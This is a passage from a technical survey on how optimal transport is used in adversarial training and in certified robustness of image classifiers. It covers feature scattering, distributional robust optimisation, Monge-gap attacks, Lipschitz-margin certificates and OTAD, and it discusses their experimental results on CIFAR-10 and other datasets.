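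| Classes trade places | The divergence is small, but attacked images of two classes are often mistaken for each other | Match only within classes or add a pairwise penalty |
| Alignment opposes classification | The two losses have opposing gradients, and clean accuracy falls | Stop the gradient through the clean branch, add cross-entropy on clean images and reduce the alignment weight |
| Clean and attacked images share normalisation statistics | The distance between their features grows during training | Keep separate statistics in training and deploy those for attacked images |
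| Too many classes for the batch | Training converges slowly or not at all | Use larger batches, fewer classes per batch or a pairwise penalty |
| The network overfits late in training | Robust accuracy on held-out images peaks and then falls | Keep the best epoch, for the control model too |
| The gain is specific to PGD | The lead over the control model disappears under AutoAttack | Check for gradient masking and report the AutoAttack score |

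## Using transport to produce the attacks a model trains on

SAT makes its training attacks with ordinary PGD and uses transport only to compare the attacked images with the clean ones. Transport can also help produce the attacks.

### Feature scattering

Zhang and Wang designed feature scattering to avoid label leaking. Ordinary training attacks follow the gradient of a loss that contains the correct label, so the perturbation can carry a trace of that label. The network may then learn to use the trace instead of the picture, and classify attacked training images better than clean ones. Feature scattering leaves labels out of the attack:

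1. Take a batch of images and shift each one at random within ε = 8 in L∞.
2. Compute the logits of the clean and shifted images. The cost of matching two images is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between their logit vectors.
3. Run the Sinkhorn algorithm with σ = 0.01 to get the transport distance between the two sets.
4. Change each pixel by ε in the direction that increases this distance, and clip the result to the allowed range.
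5. Update the network with the cross-entropy of the perturbed images against their true labels.

The random shift is needed because the distance is near its minimum when the two sets coincide, so its gradient there is almost zero. One attack step takes much less computation than the seven in PGD training, although Zhang and Wang trained for 200 epochs instead of 100. Cosine distance doesn't depend on the length of the logit vectors, so, unlike in SAT, σ doesn't need retuning when the logits grow.

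The attacker maximises a transport distance while the trainer minimises cross-entropy, so this is not a min-max problem. An attack can move the features far and still leave the classification loss low. Suppose an attacker can move the features 0 and 2 from the earlier example by up to 1.9 each. Moving them to 1.9 and 0.1 nearly exchanges them, which fools the classifier on both images but gives a squared transport distance of only 0.01. Moving them to 1.9 and 3.9 gives 3.61, but pushes the second image deeper into its own class. Training may therefore include few of the exchanges between classes that a real attacker would look for.

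On CIFAR-10, the trained network had 70.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 44.9% for PGD training. Under 100 steps of PGD with the CW loss, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct one, it had 60.6% accuracy, compared with 45.4% for PGD training. Zhang and Wang also varied how they made the training attack while keeping the other settings fixed.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW loss, 100 steps |
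|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbation | 95.3% | 29.9% | 26.2% |
| Loss with labels | 86.9% | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| Scattering, each image matched with its own copy | 87.4% | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Scattering, each image matched equally with all copies | 90.0% | 57.1% | 51.4% |
| Scattering, transport plan | 90.0% | 70.5% | 60.6% |

If these attacks measured robustness correctly, transport's 13-point lead over own-copy matching under PGD looks like strong evidence that the transport plan itself matters. The SAT experiments lack this kind of controlled comparison.

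### What the re-evaluation implies

Croce and Hein report separate results for each attack in AutoAttack, and these results show where the earlier tests went wrong. The last column gives their results for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network.

| Attack | Feature scattering | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 64.42% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 53.10% |
| APGD, DLR loss, any wrong class | 48.96% | 46.03% |
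| FAB, targeted | 38.48% | 44.75% |
| APGD, DLR loss, targeted | 37.29% | 44.28% |
| AutoAttack | 36.64% | 44.04% |

The gradient attacks give results within about two points of each other on the PGD-trained network but differ by 27 points on the feature-scattering one. Square Attack also beats APGD with cross-entropy, a clear sign of gradient masking. Attacks that target one wrong class at a time work best, possibly because the network has rarely trained on exchanges between classes, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

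Zhang and Wang checked for masking by increasing PGD to 100 steps, plotting the loss surface and testing adversarial examples from other networks, on which accuracy was at least 79.8%. The best clue to masking in their results was the difference between losses. At 100 steps, their network's accuracy fell from 68.6% with cross-entropy to 60.6% with the CW loss, while the PGD-trained network's barely changed, from 44.8% to 45.4%.

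Feature scattering provides some robustness, since an undefended network would have almost none. It is 7.4 points less robust than PGD training, but its clean accuracy is 2.8 points higher. The re-evaluation also undermines the matching study, because Croce and Hein tested only the transport version. If own-copy matching causes less masking, it could be as robust as the transport version or more so. Settling the question would require running AutoAttack on all five networks in the first table.

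### An attacker who chooses a distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) has the min-max structure that feature scattering lacks. It lets the attacker replace the whole training distribution P̂ with another distribution P, and charges for the distance between them. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made this practical for neural networks. With squared distance as the cost, the trainer minimises

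$$F(\theta) = \max_{P}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[f(\theta, z)\big] - \lambda\, W_2^2(P, \hat P)\Big\}$$

where f is the loss of the network with parameters θ on a data point z, and λ is the price of transport. A search over all distributions sounds hopeless, but it splits into one small problem per data point:

1. The squared distance is the cost of the cheapest plan from P̂ to P. Because it has a minus sign, the attacker can choose P and the plan together, and will pick the cheapest plan anyway.
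2. The only constraint left is that the right amount of mass must leave each training point. Where it goes is up to the attacker.
3. Mass that travels from ẑ<sub>i</sub> to z earns f(θ, z) and pays λ‖z − ẑ<sub>i</sub>‖². Neither amount depends on the other points, so all the mass at ẑ<sub>i</sub> should go to the z with the largest difference.

For n training points this gives

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{z}\Big\{f(\theta, z) - \lambda\|z - \hat z_i\|^2\Big\}$$

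which looks like adversarial training with a price on distance instead of a limit. In classification, Sinha and colleagues make a change of label infinitely expensive, so the attacker can alter only the image.

A defender may prefer to give the attacker a fixed budget ρ for the average squared distance. The worst-case loss is then the smallest value of λρ + F(θ) over all λ ≥ 0, where F also depends on λ.

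### Why a safe penalty weakens the attack

The maximum over z is easy to find if the expression in braces is strongly concave, because gradient ascent then leads to its only peak. Suppose the gradient of f with respect to z has Lipschitz constant L, so the loss curves upwards by at most L in any direction. The penalty curves downwards by 2λ. The total curvature is at most L − 2λ, which is negative if λ > L/2. (Sinha and colleagues write the condition as γ ≥ L because they scale the cost differently.)

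Take the loss f(z) = Lz²/2 with L = 2, so f(z) = z², and a data point at 1. The attacker maximises z² − λ(z − 1)². Setting the derivative to zero gives 2z = 2λ(z − 1), so

$$z = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda - 1}$$

At λ = 1 or below, the attacker gains without limit by moving the point further away. For λ = 2, the point moves to 2 and its loss rises from 1 to 4. For λ = 10, well inside the safe range, the point moves only to 1.11 and its loss rises to 1.23, so choosing a large enough λ to make the problem easy also keeps the attack small.

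For real networks, λ may have to be very large to be safe. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that even the Lipschitz constant of a network's output is NP-hard to compute, and that loose upper bounds for AlexNet, an early image classifier, reach about a million. L, which concerns the gradient, is generally at least as hard to bound. When λ is large enough to be safe, the attacked images stay so close to the originals that the model gets almost ordinary training. Values of λ that allow a useful attack are usually far below L/2, so the attacker's problem has many local peaks.

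ReLU networks have kinks, so their gradient has no Lipschitz constant. Sinha and colleagues therefore used smooth activations. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they chose a λ that made the problem strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Their network resisted small perturbations at least as well as networks trained with gradient-sign attacks or PGD, and every method kept at least 99% accuracy on clean images. Under large perturbations, their method did worse than the others. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

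The safe range provides a certificate, which SAT cannot. For any budget ρ and any λ, the worst-case average loss on a given dataset is at most λρ + F(θ). Take the loss z² again, with data points at 1 and 3 and λ = 2. The attack moves the points to 2 and 6, which uses a budget of ρ = 5, and F is 10, so the bound is 2 × 5 + 10 = 20. The loss after the attack is (4 + 36)/2 = 20, so the bound is exact. For a budget of 1, the same λ gives a bound of 12, while the true worst case is about 10.5.

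This certificate limits the average loss under a shared budget, not the number of images an attacker can make the model misclassify. Extending it from the training data to new data adds a term that Sinha and colleagues admit may be too large for security-critical uses. Outside the safe range, gradient ascent may miss the global maximum, in which case the computed F is too low to guarantee anything.

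### Ordinary adversarial training as a special case

The Wasserstein distance of order p uses the p-th power of distance in place of the square and takes the p-th root at the end. As p grows, the longest moves dominate. In the limit, W<sub>∞</sub> is the largest distance any mass has to travel under the best plan. If the attacker's distribution must stay within W<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε of the data, no image may move further than ε, and the images no longer share a budget. The worst distribution then consists of the worst allowed version of each image, which is the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' formula.

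With p = 2, the attacker only has to keep the root-mean-square change within the limit. An attacker with a limit of 8 could leave three quarters of the images unchanged and change the rest by 16, since √(0.25 × 16²) = 8. Uneven changes can produce a higher loss. Moving the points at 1 and 3 by 1 and 3 respectively gives a loss of 20, while moving both by √5 ≈ 2.24 has the same root-mean-square change but gives a loss of only 18.9.

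Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, turned this freedom into an attack. Each step changes image x by

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\|g\|_1}{\Upsilon}$$

where α is the step size, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to x, and Υ is the root-mean-square of ‖g‖<sub>1</sub> over the dataset. Images with steep gradients move further, and a projection keeps the whole dataset within the budget. With p = ∞, the factor ‖g‖<sub>1</sub>/Υ disappears and ordinary PGD remains. The attack uses a version of the DLR loss that is zero for misclassified images, so it doesn't waste budget on images it has already fooled.

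A distributional attack breaks a per-image limit, so its results aren't comparable with AutoAttack scores at the same ε. It suits a threat model in which an attacker controls many inputs and must keep the average change small. If the threat model limits each image separately, distributional accuracy is supplementary information.

### One framework for several training losses

The penalised objective has only one image in its loss, while TRADES compares an attacked image with its clean original. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, solve this by duplicating the data. Each training point becomes a triple (x, x, y), and the attacker may turn it into (x′, x″, y′) at a cost of

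$$c(x, x') + \infty \cdot c(x, x'') + \infty \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \ne y'\}$$

where c(x, x′) measures the distance between two images. The infinite prices fix the second copy and the label, so only the first copy can move. The loss can now use the attacked image x′, the clean image x and the label together:

- For PGD training on a mixture of clean and attacked images, it is the cross-entropy of x plus β times the cross-entropy of x′.
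- For TRADES, it is the loss given earlier, with the KL part comparing x′ with x.
- For MART, a variant that concentrates on images the network finds difficult, the KL part has an extra factor of one minus the probability of the correct class.

All three standard methods follow from a cost c that is zero up to a distance of ε and infinite beyond it. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) describes Bui and colleagues' new methods as relaxing this hard limit into a soft penalty. Bui and colleagues report that the relaxed versions were more robust than the standard ones in their experiments.

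The framework also optimises the multiplier λ. The derivative of the budgeted objective with respect to λ is the budget minus the average cost of the current attack. Gradient descent therefore raises λ when the average cost is above the budget and lowers it when the average cost is below. SAT does not fit the framework, because its divergence depends on a whole batch and can't be computed from one triple at a time.

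### Fine-tuning against a shared budget

A fixed λ corresponds to some budget, but the trainer doesn't know which one in advance. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) avoid λ by training directly on the 2023 distributional attack. They use the TRADES loss with β = 6 and a budget δ = 8/255, and limit the root-mean-square change across images instead of the change to each image.

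The budget covers the whole training set, but the network trains on one batch at a time. Before each batch, the method estimates Υ from a random tenth of the training images. It then gives the batch a budget of δΥ<sub>B</sub>/Υ, where Υ<sub>B</sub> is the same quantity computed on the batch alone. Batches with steeper gradients therefore get a larger budget. The resulting attack is weaker than one that divides the budget across the full dataset, but stronger than PGD with the same limit on every image.

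Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five robust networks from RobustBench for up to 20 epochs, using only CIFAR-10 images. Before fine-tuning, they perturbed the weights slightly to reduce overfitting. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Original training data | Clean | Limit on each image | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (original TRADES network) | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
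| CIFAR-10 (with data filtering) | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Added real images | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Every network became more robust to the distributional attack and less accurate on clean images. Robustness to attacks with a per-image limit improved only for the two networks that had trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The other three lost between 1.4 and 3.1 points, perhaps because fine-tuning on 40,000 images erased some of what they had learned from much larger datasets. Under a per-image threat model, the method therefore made those three networks both less robust and less accurate.

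The tests used 20-step attacks, which are weaker than AutoAttack. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 53.1% for the original TRADES network, about four points below its starting score here, so the small gains with a per-image limit need a stronger test. The larger distributional gains were measured with the same kind of attack used in training. A control network fine-tuned with ordinary TRADES for the same 20 epochs would show how much of each gain comes from the shared budget. Retraining only the last layer reduced both kinds of robustness for the original TRADES network but gave the best distributional results for the two networks trained on synthetic images.

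### Wasted transport

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* addresses penalties below the safe range, where gradient ascent from each image can end at a poor local peak. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues rewrite the attack as one map T that sends every data point to its attacked version:

$$F(\theta) = \max_{T}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[f(\theta, T(\hat z_i)) - \lambda\|T(\hat z_i) - \hat z_i\|^2\Big]$$

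If two points could swap destinations and lower the total transport cost, the map wasn't optimal, because the same destinations would still be used and the total loss would not change. The same argument works for any number of points, so the best map must be cyclically monotone, like the optimal maps in Brenier's theorem.

The Monge gap of a map is the squared distance per point that reassigning its destinations would save, so any map falls short of the best attack by at least λ times its gap. This is only a lower bound, because a map with no gap can still be a very weak attack, such as the map that leaves every point where it is.

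An example in the paper has two data points, at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and a loss with a low peak on the right and a high one on the left. With λ = 3, gradient ascent moves the first point to (2.17, 1.98), near the low peak, and the second to (−3.96, −2.00), near the high one. The average squared distance is 18.3, but exchanging the destinations would reduce it to 14.0. The gap is 4.3, so the attack's average score is at least 3 × 4.3 = 12.9 below the best possible. The average score is 259 for the original map, 272 after the exchange, and about 403 if both points go to the high peak. In this case, most of the improvement comes from sending both points to the high peak rather than from removing wasted transport.

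The argument is weak for classification because it assumes that the loss at a destination is the same whichever point arrives there, but an image keeps its label when it moves. In the earlier example, the attack that exchanged features 0 and 2 has a Monge gap of 3.60, and reassigning the destinations would remove the gap by undoing the attack. If labels can't change, the best map has to be cyclically monotone only among images of the same class. A rule that covers all classes could exclude the most harmful attacks.

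### Restarts and convex networks

Multi-start particle ascent (MPA) lets the images in a batch share what their searches have found:

1. Start with a pool that contains the clean images of the batch.
2. For each image, pick the member of the pool with the highest loss minus λ times its squared distance from that image.
3. Run several steps of gradient ascent from there, separately for each image.
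4. Put the results in a new pool and repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
5. Make one last assignment as in step 2, and train on the chosen images.

Several images may share the same member of the pool, as in the example with two peaks. After the last assignment, switching an image to another's result would bring no gain, which makes the map cyclically monotone on the batch. For a classifier, the loss in step 2 should use the label of the image receiving the assignment. Comparing every image with every result takes on the order of B² operations for a batch of B images.

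The other method trains a second network to produce the attacks. This is an input-convex neural network, which outputs a single number ψ(z) that is a convex function of its input z. The function is convex because the weights between hidden layers are positive and the activation functions are convex and never decrease. The attack is the gradient T = ∇ψ, which is cyclically monotone because ψ is convex. T starts close to the identity map. For each batch, training takes several steps to strengthen the attack and then updates the classifier. Unlike PGD, the attack network carries its training over from one batch to the next.

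### Results on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 0.5. Their baselines include particle ascent, which is Sinha and colleagues' method with a smaller λ, and an attack network without the convexity constraint. Two other baselines, Sinkhorn DRO and Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO, add entropy to the attacker's problem and draw random samples from the worst distribution.

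| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Monge gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 0.00081 | 659 s |
| Particle ascent | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 0.00080 | 1,320 s |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.00% | 53.12% | 49.61% | 0.0014 | 6,241 s |
| Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO | 91.03% | 53.28% | 50.37% | 0.0056 | 6,396 s |
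| Unconstrained attack network | 89.46% | 50.34% | 44.27% | 0.0033 | 11,051 s |
| MPA | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 0.00047 | 3,612 s |
| Input-convex attack network | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 0.0000001 | 4,037 s |

The input-convex network beat adversarial training by 7.5 points under AutoAttack and had better clean accuracy, but took about six times as long to train. Its scores under PGD and AutoAttack differ by only 0.4 points. This is reassuring given the results for feature scattering, though a small difference doesn't rule out gradient masking.

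These robust accuracies are low. At the same limit, Croce and Hein measured between 66.1% and 72.9% for five CIFAR-10 networks, with clean accuracies between 88.0% and 91.1%. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say that they were not trying to build the strongest possible training procedure, and that their methods can be added to better ones. But their adversarial-training baseline reached only 50.3%, so the 7.5-point gain over it may shrink or disappear in a stronger setup.

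The Monge gap probably doesn't explain the gain either. The two most robust networks have the smallest gaps, as the theory suggests, but Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO has the largest gap and is the most robust of the baselines. All the gaps are also tiny. If λ was 1, for example, the bound implies that particle ascent fell short of the best attack by at least 0.0008, which is negligible for a cross-entropy loss.

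Gaps this small are to be expected in pixel space. If an attack moves each image by at most 0.5 and all the images are at least 1 apart, swapping their destinations cannot save any distance. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 10% of the pixel range at every value are about 5.5 apart. Unless the training attacks were much larger than the test limit, swapping destinations could have saved almost no distance.

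MPA may have done better than particle ascent because its rounds included more gradient steps, which would also explain part of the longer training time. Running particle ascent for the same total number of steps would test this. For the convex network, the best control in the table is the unconstrained network, which was 13.4 points less robust. That is good evidence that the architecture matters, but the convex network's carefully chosen starting point and automatic step sizes may also have contributed.

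The methods also did well on images that no attacker had altered. On CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects to the test images, MPA averaged 83.2% and the input-convex network 82.8%, compared with 81.9% for ordinary training and 79.9% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, the input-convex network scored 82.6%, the best of the robust methods, but ordinary training reached 87.1%.

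### What the 2026 guarantees add

Sinha and colleagues' guarantees depend on a large λ. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove results for any λ > 0, but these are mainly about how well the attacker's problem can be solved. If the local searches in MPA run until they converge, the pool stops changing after finitely many rounds. If the data distribution has positive density everywhere, the probability that MPA comes within any chosen tolerance of the best attack approaches one as the batch grows. Real images occupy a small part of a 3,072-dimensional space, so this second result offers little assurance for a practical batch size.

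Another result connects the attack to the quality of training. If the loss is convex in the network's parameters, then after H steps the average parameters θ̄ satisfy

$$F(\bar\theta) - F(\theta^*) \;\le\; \frac{C}{\sqrt{H}} + \text{average shortfall of the attacks}$$

where θ* is the best choice of parameters and C is a constant. More training reduces only the first term, so the bound can't fall below the average amount by which the training attacks missed the true worst case. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues only expect the result to hold near a local minimum. None of these results certifies a trained classifier's accuracy on a new image under attack.

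## Limiting how far a small input change can move a representation

Certifying a single image requires a limit on how much the network can magnify a change to its input, and the Lipschitz constant provides one. If the vector of logits has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of L2 length r can move it by at most Lr. Adversarial training may reduce this constant as a side effect, but the builder still doesn't know its value. Some defences constrain the weights so that the constant is known from the start. OTAD leaves the weights unconstrained and instead recomputes each test image's representation so that it changes smoothly with the input.

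### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

To change the answer, an attack has to close the margin M, which is the correct logit minus the largest wrong one. If the logit vector moves by a distance d, the gap between two logits can shrink by at most √2·d, which happens when one falls by d/√2 and the other rises by the same amount. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, use this to show that no perturbation shorter than

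$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change the answer. Suppose a network with L = 4 gives an image logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The margin is 2, so the guaranteed radius is 2/(1.414 × 4), or about 0.35. Halving L would double it. On a CIFAR-10 image this radius covers an L∞ limit of only about 1.6 brightness levels, because small changes to all 3,072 values add up to a long L2 perturbation. Multiplying every logit by 100 can defeat PGD, but it doesn't improve the certificate, because M and L grow by the same factor.

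L is hard to find. A guarantee needs an upper bound on L, and the usual one multiplies the constants of all the layers. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite a loose bound of about a million for AlexNet. With that bound, a margin of 2 guarantees a radius of 0.0000014, far less than one brightness level.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated where the slack comes from in an ordinary trained network. Most of it came from the multiplication, which gave a bound about 40 times the network's actual constant. The other sources were much smaller. The constant for the whole input space was 1.13 times the constant near a typical image, and the smallest perturbation that fooled the network was 1.8 times the radius computed from that local constant. Taking the bound into account during training can reduce the slack from multiplication.

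Their training method adds √2·cL to the logit of every wrong class before it computes the loss, where c is the desired radius. In the example, c = 0.5 adds 2.83, which makes the logits 5, 5.83 and 3.83. A wrong class now has the largest logit, so training has to widen the margin or reduce L. If c is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless. Any defence that limits L risks losing accuracy in this way.

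### Training a 1-Lipschitz network with a transport loss

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, fix the constant at 1 and use a loss designed for such networks. It comes from the Wasserstein distance of order 1, which charges for distance instead of squared distance. By a result called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality,

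$$W_1(P_+, P_-) = \max_{f \text{ 1-Lipschitz}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_+}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_-}[f(x)] \Big)$$

where P<sub>+</sub> and P<sub>−</sub> are the distributions of two classes and f gives each image a score. A 1-Lipschitz score can't change by more than the distance between two images, so the average scores of the classes can't differ by more than the cost of transporting one class to the other. The best score makes them differ by exactly that cost. A classifier can then use the sign of the score, with a suitable threshold.

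This classifier can fail even when the classes are easy to separate. Suppose the images lie on a line, with half of the negative class at 0 and half at 10, and a quarter of the positive class at 1 and the rest at 6. The best transport score assigns 0 to the negative images at 0 and 2 to those at 10, and it assigns 1 to the positive images at 1 and 6 to those at 6. The average scores of the two classes differ by 3.75, the full transport cost, but no threshold separates the classes because the positive images at 1 score lower than the negative images at 10.

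Serrurier and colleagues therefore add a hinge term, which penalises every image that is misclassified or too close to the threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_-}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_+}[f(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, m - y f(x))\big]$$

Here y is +1 or −1, m is the required margin and λ is the weight of the hinge term. With m = 0.5 and a large λ, the scores in the example become −0.5 for both groups of negative images, and 0.5 and 3.5 for the positive ones. The classes are now separate, and the difference between their averages has fallen only from 3.75 to 3.25. The new loss still corresponds to a transport problem, but the plan may now move more than the usual mass from some images, so it can concentrate on close pairs from opposite classes, which are the hardest to classify.

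Since f is 1-Lipschitz and zero at the decision boundary, |f(x)| is a guaranteed L2 radius around each image x within which the predicted class cannot change. The hinge term stops affecting an image's score once the image is outside the margin, but the transport term keeps pushing the score away from zero, which enlarges the radius.

For the theoretically best score, the radius can be exact. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet et al., 2022) proves that if a gap separates the classes and the margin is small enough, the nearest adversarial example is x − f(x)∇f(x). A single gradient step then finds the best attack, and it moves the image along the transport plan towards the other class. In the example, the image at 6 has a score of 3.5, and its nearest boundary is exactly 3.5 away, at 9.5. A trained network only approximates this score, so its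 radius may understate the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Classification with more than two classes uses one score per class. The guaranteed radius is half the gap between the two highest scores, because a perturbation of length r can lower one by r and raise the other by r. (The √2 in the earlier formula applies when the constant limits the whole logit vector instead of each logit.)

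The method keeps each layer 1-Lipschitz by dividing the layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value. The Björck algorithm then brings the other singular values close to 1 as well, because the ideal score has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere and layers that shrink some directions would make the score too flat. ReLU can also shorten the gradient by setting negative values to zero, so the network sorts values in pairs instead. These steps make training up to three times slower but do not slow down image classification.

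The guarantee isn't strict for convolutional layers, as Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge. A robustness certificate needs a strict bound, which for a layer with a k × k kernel requires an extra division by k. They divide instead by a slightly smaller average factor. For a 3 × 3 kernel, this factor is 2.94 on a 32 × 32 feature map and 2.75 on an 8 × 8 one. Their CIFAR-10 network, as described in the 2020 version of the paper, has six 3 × 3 convolutions. If every layer reached its worst case, the network's Lipschitz constant could be about 1.35 instead of 1.

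The clearest test of the transport term was detecting glasses in photographs of faces from CelebA. All the networks had the same basic architecture. The table gives accuracy on 128-by-128 colour images under L2 attacks, including the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.

| Training | Clean | One step, ε = 2 | PGD, ε = 2 | Carlini–Wagner, ε = 2 | One step, ε = 5 | PGD, ε = 5 | Carlini–Wagner, ε = 5 |
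|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 98.0% | 90.5% | 82.0% | 32.1% | 83.0% | 61.4% | 13.2% |
| 1-Lipschitz, hinge only | 97.2% | 86.8% | 88.7% | 80.8% | 37.7% | 34.9% | 29.5% |
| 1-Lipschitz, hinge and transport | 96.1% | 87.4% | 88.8% | 88.6% | 64.0% | 69.8% | 56.4% |

Adding transport to the hinge loss raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack by 7.8 points at ε = 2 and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. At ε = 5 it raised accuracy by 27 points to 56.4%, which is still below the 62% that a program would get under any attack by always answering "no glasses", since only 38% of the people wear glasses.

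The one-step attack also beat PGD on the transport network at both sizes, so PGD was probably badly tuned. With a 1-Lipschitz network, the builder can avoid this problem by calculating the share of test images that are correctly classified and have a guaranteed radius above ε. No attack within ε can push accuracy below that share.

### A regularised embedding without a guarantee

Li, Min and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Transport Classifier*, use transport to shape the representation without limiting the Lipschitz constant. They reason that images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. An encoder compresses each CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 values to 16, close to an estimate of 17 for the dataset's intrinsic dimension, and a small classifier works on the result. A third network, the discriminator, estimates the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the embeddings and random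 samples from a Gaussian. The encoder learns to reduce this distance while also learning to classify.

Without the discriminator, the compressed network was about as vulnerable as an undefended one on CIFAR-10 and more vulnerable on MNIST. With both the discriminator and adversarial training, its accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03 in L∞ was 51.3%, compared with 42.3% for adversarial training alone. A later paper on the method, *Towards Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Regularization* by Li, Min and colleagues, reports 47.2% and 35.6% for the same comparison under AutoAttack. The 35.6% baseline is weak, since Croce and Hein measured 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network at a slightly larger ε.

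The method does not limit how far a perturbation can move a single image's embedding. The theorem behind it concerns the transport cost between the true labels and the classifier's outputs, not perturbations. A Gaussian target may even work against robustness. It has no empty regions, so if the embeddings matched it perfectly, there would be no gaps between the classes.

### How OTAD learns a transport map

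Gai and colleagues argue that constraining the Lipschitz constant throughout training makes it harder to find an accurate classifier. In their comparison, a 1-Lipschitz network called SOC+ reached 77.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while their ordinary vision transformer reached 90.3%. OTAD trains a network without such a constraint, keeps the representations of the training images, and uses them to compute smooth representations for new images.

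The network must be residual, which means that each block adds a correction to its input: x<sup>k</sup> = x<sup>k−1</sup> + R<sub>k</sub>(x<sup>k−1</sup>). Training minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on how far each block moves each image:

$$\sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\big(H(R(x_i)), y_i\big) + \alpha \sum_{i}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \big\|R_k(x_i^{k-1})\big\|^2$$

R(x) is the representation after all m blocks, H is a linear classifier and α is the weight of the penalty.

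The Benamou–Brenier formula connects the penalty to optimal transport. It describes optimal transport as the flow that uses the least energy, in which particles travel in straight lines at constant speed. The penalty is likewise lowest when the blocks move an image in a straight line by equal steps. If three blocks have to move an image by 6 in total, equal steps of 2 give a penalty of 12, while steps of 4, 1 and 1 give 18, and any detour increases the penalty. In general, moving an image by a distance D through m blocks gives a penalty of at least D²/m. If the set of final representations is fixed, the penalty is therefore lowest when images are paired with final representations so that the total squared distance is smallest, which is the optimal transport plan.

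But the set isn't fixed, and the classification loss also restricts the pairing. If the plan with the least total movement would send an image of a cat to a representation that the classifier labels as a dog, the network has to use a longer route. It learns a transport map only to the extent that pairings that need little movement also give the right labels. In practice, Gai and colleagues rely on ordinary weight decay, which Gai and Zhang had earlier found to have a similar effect to the penalty.

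The trained network is still easy to attack. The penalty limits how far the training images move, but does little to constrain the map between them. If each R<sub>k</sub> has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, a block can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, and ten blocks by a factor of about 58. OTAD therefore replaces the network's map with a smoother one that still sends every training image x<sub>i</sub> to its original representation z<sub>i</sub> = R(x<sub>i</sub>).

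### How OTAD computes a new representation

For a test image x′, OTAD works as follows:

1. Find the K nearest training images, usually ten, and look up their stored representations.
2. Look for a smooth convex function, called the potential, whose gradient at each neighbour x<sub>i</sub> equals z<sub>i</sub>. By Brenier's theorem, optimal transport maps are gradients of convex functions.
3. If no such function exists, relax the smoothness limits or replace the neighbour that causes the conflict, and try again.
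4. Compute a gradient z′ at x′ that is consistent with the potential.
5. Pass z′ to the linear classifier H.

Two constants, L and l, control the convex integration problem (steps 2 to 4). L limits how fast the gradient can change, so the map can stretch distances by at most a factor of L. l sets the potential's minimum curvature. In one dimension, the map's slope must stay between l and L. A positive l prevents the map from sending two different images to the same representation, but the main experiments start with l = 0.

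With l = 0, step 2 needs a potential value u<sub>i</sub> for each neighbour such that, for every pair,

$$u_i \ge u_j + \langle z_j,\, x_i - x_j\rangle + \frac{1}{2L}\|z_i - z_j\|^2$$

The first two terms on the right are the height of the tangent at x<sub>j</sub>, and a convex function never goes below its tangents. The last term requires a larger gap above the tangent when the gradients differ. A linear program can find suitable values. Step 4 then minimises the potential v at the test image:

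$$\min_{v,\,z'} v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \ge u_i + \langle z_i,\, x' - x_i\rangle + \frac{1}{2L}\|z' - z_i\|^2 \ \text{ for every neighbour } i$$

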